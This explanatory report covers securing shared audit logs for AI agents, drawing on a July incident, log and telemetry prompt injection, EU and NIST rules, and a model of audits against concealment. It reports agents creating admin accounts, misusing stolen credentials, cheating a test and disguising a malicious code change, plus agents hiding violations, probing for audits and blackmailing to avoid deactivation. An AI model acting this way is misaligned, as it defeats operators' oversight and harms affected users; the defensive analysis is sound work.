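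An agent that can create accounts can get around a per-account quota, unless all its accounts also count towards a shared limit on the run or user it belongs to. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the company's models had created.

Quotas for individual agents also do little to limit a group. The July board's 70,000 messages and files came from about 1,200 agents over five days, an average of fewer than 60 per agent. Few operators would set a limit low enough to stop that. The total was much easier to notice, because a store that should contain software packages had acquired more than a million message entries. An operator should therefore monitor how fast the whole log grows and how many agents are writing to it.

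### Secrets and personal data in entries

Agents handle passwords, customers' addresses and private documents, and any of these can end up in a log, where everyone with read access can see them. On 10 July, one agent posted the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users on the message board, where other agents could use them. On 19 July, agents in a separate run found a secret key that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package store, and used it to regain administrator access.

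Sending a log to an outside AI service for analysis also exposes any secrets in the log. Hugging Face analyzed the logs on its own computers with GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, because the commercial models it tried first refused to process records of an attack. This also meant that no credentials in the logs left the company.

Redaction removes sensitive text before it reaches the log. The harness can replace anything that looks like a password or card number with a label such as "credential removed". If the harness signs its entries, it has to redact them before signing, because any later change by the log service would invalidate the signature. The log service can still reject an entry that appears to contain a secret, as long as it doesn't copy the secret into its record of the refusal.

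Filtering works much better against accidents than against an agent that is trying to get data past the filter. The agents that attacked Hugging Face split up and encrypted much of what they sent, and a program that searches for card numbers would find nothing in such text. Fixed fields help more against these agents because they leave less room for such text.

Plain hashing protects short values poorly here, as it does the payment amounts in Emirdag's records. An eight-digit bank account number has only 100 million possibilities, which an ordinary computer can try in minutes. An HMAC prevents this as long as readers of the log don't have the key. The same account number still gives the same result, so an auditor could see that entries 12 and 57 refer to the same account, or that supplier A's account changed between two payments, without learning the account numbers.

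Shah and Kathrotia recommend this method for fixed identifiers. For text that someone may need to read in full, they recommend a separate store that is either encrypted or has restricted access. The shared log then contains a reference to the text and a hash of the text. For the wholesaler, the auditor could then read a disputed supplier email, while the three agents could read neither the email nor the log. However, the operator would have to protect a second store, which contains mostly sensitive material.

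If a working credential still gets into a log, someone may copy it before the text is removed. The operator should therefore cancel the credential first and then decide what to do about the entry.

### Text that steers an AI reader

An attacker can plant instructions for an AI reader, the problem studied in *LogJack*, without permission to use the log. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (2025) examines agents that diagnose and repair faults in computer systems, a use known as AIOps. These agents read telemetry, the measurements and messages that programs produce as they run. An outsider can send a website a request that causes an error, and the website's software will correctly log the error along with some of the outsider's text. If that text suggests a false cause and a harmful repair, the agent may carry out the repair. Shah and Kathrotia cite the study as evidence that manipulated telemetry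 can steer such agents.

Restricting log writers can't prevent this, because the website's software is a permitted writer and its entry is accurate. The study's defence filters the telemetry before the agent reads it. Telemetry has a regular structure and usually contains little text from users, so a program can find the parts that an outsider could have written and remove or replace them. In the researchers' own tests, this reliably blocked the attacks without making the agents worse at their normal work.

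The filter would probably be less effective on a log of AI agents' actions, where much of the useful content comes from outside. An auditor asking why the payments agent paid supplier B may need the exact wording of the invoice. The wholesaler could give an AI reader the filtered version and keep the original for human readers.

The July incident also shows how readily agents can act on what they read in a shared record. In a random sample of 30 agents from the message board, Wijk and colleagues found that 9 had received work assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Many of these agents had their own reason to cooperate because they wanted to get around the same test, so the figures don't show how an agent with an ordinary task would respond.

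Log text can influence an AI reader even when nobody planted it for that purpose. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts and found that it often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had another copy of the model review the case, and its review suggested that the first summary might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents on the board had approved it.

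One precaution is to label each piece of text with its source before a model reads it. The harness or the log service has to add the label, because an attacker can write a false one inside the text. Shah and Kathrotia describe a test in which a single planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Matching each result to a tool call that the agent had actually made fixed this weakness.

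Summaries need the same care, because they can combine trusted and untrusted entries. Labelling the whole summary as untrusted is safe, but after a few rounds of summarising, almost everything in the log has that label. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, or recording the source of each claim.

An operator can also limit what the reader can do. In some designs that Shah and Kathrotia describe, a model only extracts particular facts, and a program with fixed rules decides whether to allow an action. The wholesaler's log reader could report that an entry recommends a £5,000 refund, and the program would refuse the refund unless the company's approval system had a matching approval. The model could still be wrong about the log, but misleading it with a false entry would not be enough to get a refund paid.

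## What laws and standards require of log writers

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for some AI systems. The main US catalogue of security controls requires organisations to protect their logs and limit who can administer them. Neither has a rule about which agents may append an entry.

### The EU AI Act

The Act's logging rules apply to high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, including hiring, education and access to essential services. Annex I covers systems that are parts of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as toys. The furniture wholesaler's ordering, payments and stock agents probably fall outside both groups, but an agent that screened the wholesaler's job applicants would be high-risk.

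Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system once it is in use. Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must record the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result.

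Article 12 requires automatic recording but not a separate writer, an authenticated sender or tamper evidence, so a log written by the agent's own harness can satisfy it. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use or outputs. That might cover an intruder who edits the log, but it is harder to apply to a screening agent that edits its own log.

Articles 19 and 26(6), as adopted in 2024, cover retention. Article 19 applies to the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and Article 26(6) to the deployer, which uses it. Each must keep the automatically generated logs that it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Whichever company hosts the screening agent, its vendor or the wholesaler, will probably have to keep most of the logs. Neither article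 requires an independent custodian like the one in Emirdag's design.

If the screening agent's copies sign with short-lived keys, the wholesaler should keep the records of those keys for as long as it keeps the log. Sharing a log makes retention harder, because the wholesaler may have to delete applicants' personal data while keeping the payment records in the same log. The wholesaler could store the applicants' data outside the hash chain, as Kodathala's gateway does, but giving the screening agent its own log would be simpler.

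None of these duties applies yet. The logging rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. An amending regulation moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new dates cover the chapter's first three sections, which contain all three logging articles. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same dates in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, according to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

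Even a log that complies with Article 12 may not settle a dispute. Suppose the wholesaler claims that a person reviewed every rejected application, and the screening agent's harness has automatically recorded "reviewed by a person" 400 times. As with the emails, an auditor would have to compare that log with others, such as the reviewers' sign-in records and the mail gateway's log of rejections.

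### An administrator that is also under audit

The NIST control on audit logging failures is part of a catalogue called SP 800-53, which US federal agencies have to use and many companies use voluntarily. An organisation starts from a low, moderate or high baseline, depending on how much harm a failure could cause, and each baseline includes a different set of controls.

Suppose the wholesaler adds a maintenance agent that installs software updates. It has administrator rights on the server that holds the shared audit log, so it can delete entries, stop the log service and read any key stored there.

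Control AU-9, which is in all three baselines, requires the wholesaler to protect its logs and logging tools from unauthorized access, modification and deletion, and to alert designated staff when it detects any of these. If the wholesaler gave the agent full control of the server, the agent's deletion of a log file was arguably authorized, so the wholesaler has to exclude the log from the agent's authority and enforce that exclusion outside the model.

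An instruction in the agent's prompt would not be enough. Jing told three language models to require explicit approval for any dangerous action, then asked them to judge 150 cases five times each. They permitted 78% of the dangerous operations. One model treated the request "please execute this" as approval and permitted every dangerous operation.

AU-9 has seven enhancements, which are stricter additions to the basic control:

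| Enhancement | What it requires | What the maintenance agent might still do |
|---|---|---|
| AU-9(1) | Write the log to hardware that prevents overwriting | Stop the software that writes the log |
| AU-9(2) | Store entries on a physically separate system at set intervals | Change entries before the next transfer |
| AU-9(3) | Protect the log's integrity with cryptography | Use a signing key stored on the server |
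| AU-9(4) | Let only some privileged users manage logging | Use its administrator rights to restore its own access |
| AU-9(5) | Require two people to approve moving or deleting entries | Approve in their names, if it has their credentials |
| AU-9(6) | Give some privileged users read-only access | Read what other agents have recorded |
| AU-9(7) | Store the log under a different operating system | Log in there, if it has credentials for that system |

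AU-9(4) comes closest to restricting who can write to the log. NIST explains that an administrator who is also the subject of an audit can stop the logging or change the records, which is almost exactly the maintenance agent's position. But an administrator can usually undo the restriction on an ordinary server, so the wholesaler also needs AU-9(2), with a second machine for which the agent has no credentials.

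Like an anchor, the second machine protects only what it has already received, so the server should send each entry immediately. The agent could still stop the transfers, so the second machine should raise an alert when it receives nothing.

A company can follow the moderate baseline, which includes AU-9(4), without separate storage or cryptographic protection. Only the high baseline includes those. The moderate baseline seems too weak for an agent that reads outside text and can run hundreds of commands an hour, though it was perhaps reasonable when administrators were a few known employees.

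AU-10, on non-repudiation, is also only in the high baseline. It requires evidence that an individual, or a process acting for one, performed particular actions, so that they can't credibly deny it later. If the server holds the signing keys of the wholesaler's other agents, the maintenance agent can sign entries in their names, and a valid signature is weak evidence of who wrote an entry. Two enhancements also require the organisation to tie information to the identity of whoever produced it and to check that link. Applied to a log, they would require something like the comparison of author and sender that stopped the bay 4 sub-agent from writing as the payments agent.

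Identifying the person behind the agent is harder. Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably achieve all three.

AC-5 requires separation of duties, so an organisation must identify tasks that one party should not combine and set permissions to keep them separate. For example, NIST says that staff who administer access controls should not also administer audit functions. The maintenance agent does both on its server, so the wholesaler has to remove one of those duties from it.

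Giving the log to a second agent would formally separate the duties. But according to an industry analysis that Jing cites, a person can't approve their own request, while agents can do so "by routing through each other". The July incident also showed how readily agents may cooperate once they can exchange messages. It would be safer for a person or a program with fixed rules to administer the log.

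Even full compliance with AU-9 would not stop a maintenance agent with permission to append from recording an update it never installed.

### Guidance written for agents

NIST has begun work on agents specifically. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and asked for comments on how agents could log their actions in a tamper-proof and verifiable way and how to link those actions to a person's authorization. The paper proposes a project and sets no requirements. In 2025, NIST had also proposed adapting SP 800-53 to AI through control overlays, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents.

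Two newer NIST drafts give little guidance on log permissions. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* reports that AI 300-1 covers documentation only for datasets and models, leaving whole systems to future work, and that AI 200-2 covers evaluation. The most relevant item in the paper's September 2026 survey is a list of risks for agents from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The list recommends logging the arguments of tool calls, such as an email's recipient. The minimum audit fields in AIMS omit these arguments.

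The 2026 Singapore Consensus has broader support, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) prepared it after a meeting in Singapore in May. A companion report on managing the risks of agents sets out ten principles, beginning with least privilege, traceable identity and auditability. Restrictions on log writers draw on all three. Under least privilege, the stock agent could add entries to the log but not edit them. Its entries would carry the right name under traceable identity, and auditability would mean that someone else could check the record.

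The Consensus describes itself as a scientific document, not a policy document, so an operator can't be in breach of it. It also warns that the evidence behind its ten principles varies widely, and that practices for systems with many agents are still being researched. A shared log is part of such a system. Bengio and colleagues list infrastructure to identify and authenticate agents among the research priorities, which suggests that they don't regard traceable identity as a solved problem.

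### When random audits deter an agent

A protected log has little effect on behaviour if nobody reads it, and few operators have the resources to check every run. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) uses an economic model to study when occasional random audits are enough. In the model, an agent chooses between an authorized action and a violation. If it chooses the violation, it also decides how much effort to put into concealing it, such as by rewriting its command history or using a part of the system with weaker logging.

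The model's provider writes the agent's training objective, so it can set the penalty for a violation. Gans and Holden find that rare audits deter every type of agent if three conditions hold:

- evidence of the violation survives concealment
- the agent can't learn before it acts whether it will face an audit
- the penalty can be made larger than the loss of the task's reward

A simplified version shows how these conditions work. Let g be what the agent gains from a violation, c the cost of concealing it, p the probability of an audit, d the probability that an audit finds the evidence, and S the penalty. The agent's expected net gain is:

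g − c − p × d × S

Suppose the gain is 10 and the penalty is 30. Without concealment, an audit finds the evidence 90% of the time. Concealment costs the agent 4 and reduces this to 30%. The agent then behaves as follows:

| Audit probability | Net gain, not concealed | Net gain, concealed | What the agent does | Chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.6 | 4.2 | Violates openly | 18% |
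| 30% | 1.9 | 3.3 | Violates and conceals | 9% |
| 70% | −8.9 | −0.3 | Complies | None |

Gans and Holden prove that auditing more can lower the chance of catching an agent that continues to violate, because concealment becomes worthwhile. For example, increasing audits from 20% to 30% can halve that chance. An operator who finds fewer violations after adding audits therefore can't assume that fewer occurred.

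To deter the agent, the expected penalty has to cancel the gain from every way of violating:

p ≥ (g − c) / (d × S)

Concealment sets the stricter requirement, since (10 − 4) / 0.3 = 20. The provider has to audit two-thirds of runs if the penalty is 30, but only 1% if it is 2,000. If the agent can lose only a reward of 10, even auditing every run is not enough.

If the agent can erase the evidence completely for the same cost of 4, d is 0 and the agent gains 6, whatever the penalty and however often the provider audits. This case is the model's strongest argument for restricting write access, because a larger penalty won't deter an agent that can easily erase the log. The provider would have to protect the evidence, make concealment harder or reduce what the agent gains from violating.

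The second condition is just as important. If the agent can give up 2 to learn whether it will be audited, it can break the rules only when it won't be. It then gains (1 − p) × 10 − 2 on average, so the provider has to audit at least 80% of runs to deter it, and a larger penalty makes no difference. *Blindfold* (2026) reports that agents in the systems it covers could get this information without giving up anything. A shared log could also leak it, for example if the audit program appends "run selected for review" where the agent can read it before acting.

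If the wholesaler buys its models from a provider, it can't meet the third condition by itself because it doesn't write their training objective. It would have to rely on the other remedies, of which protecting the log is probably the easiest for it to control.

Gans and Holden apply the model to the July attack on Hugging Face and conclude that evidence of the main violation survived the agents' known attempts to alter it. The other two conditions failed. The agents expected at worst to be disqualified from the task, so they had nothing to lose by cheating on an unsolvable one. OpenAI had also fixed its scoring method in advance, which gave the agents a reason to find out how it worked. On Gans and Holden's analysis, a better-protected log alone would not have deterred the attack. They suggest giving agents credit for stopping when they can't complete a task by permitted means.

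Gans and Holden's model is theoretical. They did not test it on agents, and their working paper has not been peer reviewed. They assume that an agent understands the odds of an audit and acts on them, and they acknowledge that a stated penalty may not change what a trained agent prefers. An agent that uses the provider's own computers may also give up nothing to conceal its actions.

One experiment suggests that agents can respond to the probability of being audited. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* tested three leading models in scenarios where earlier models had used blackmail to avoid deactivation. As the audit probability stated in the prompt rose from 0 to 95%, harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points. But telling a model about audits is different from training it with penalties, and the experiment didn't test whether the models would alter a log to avoid being caught.
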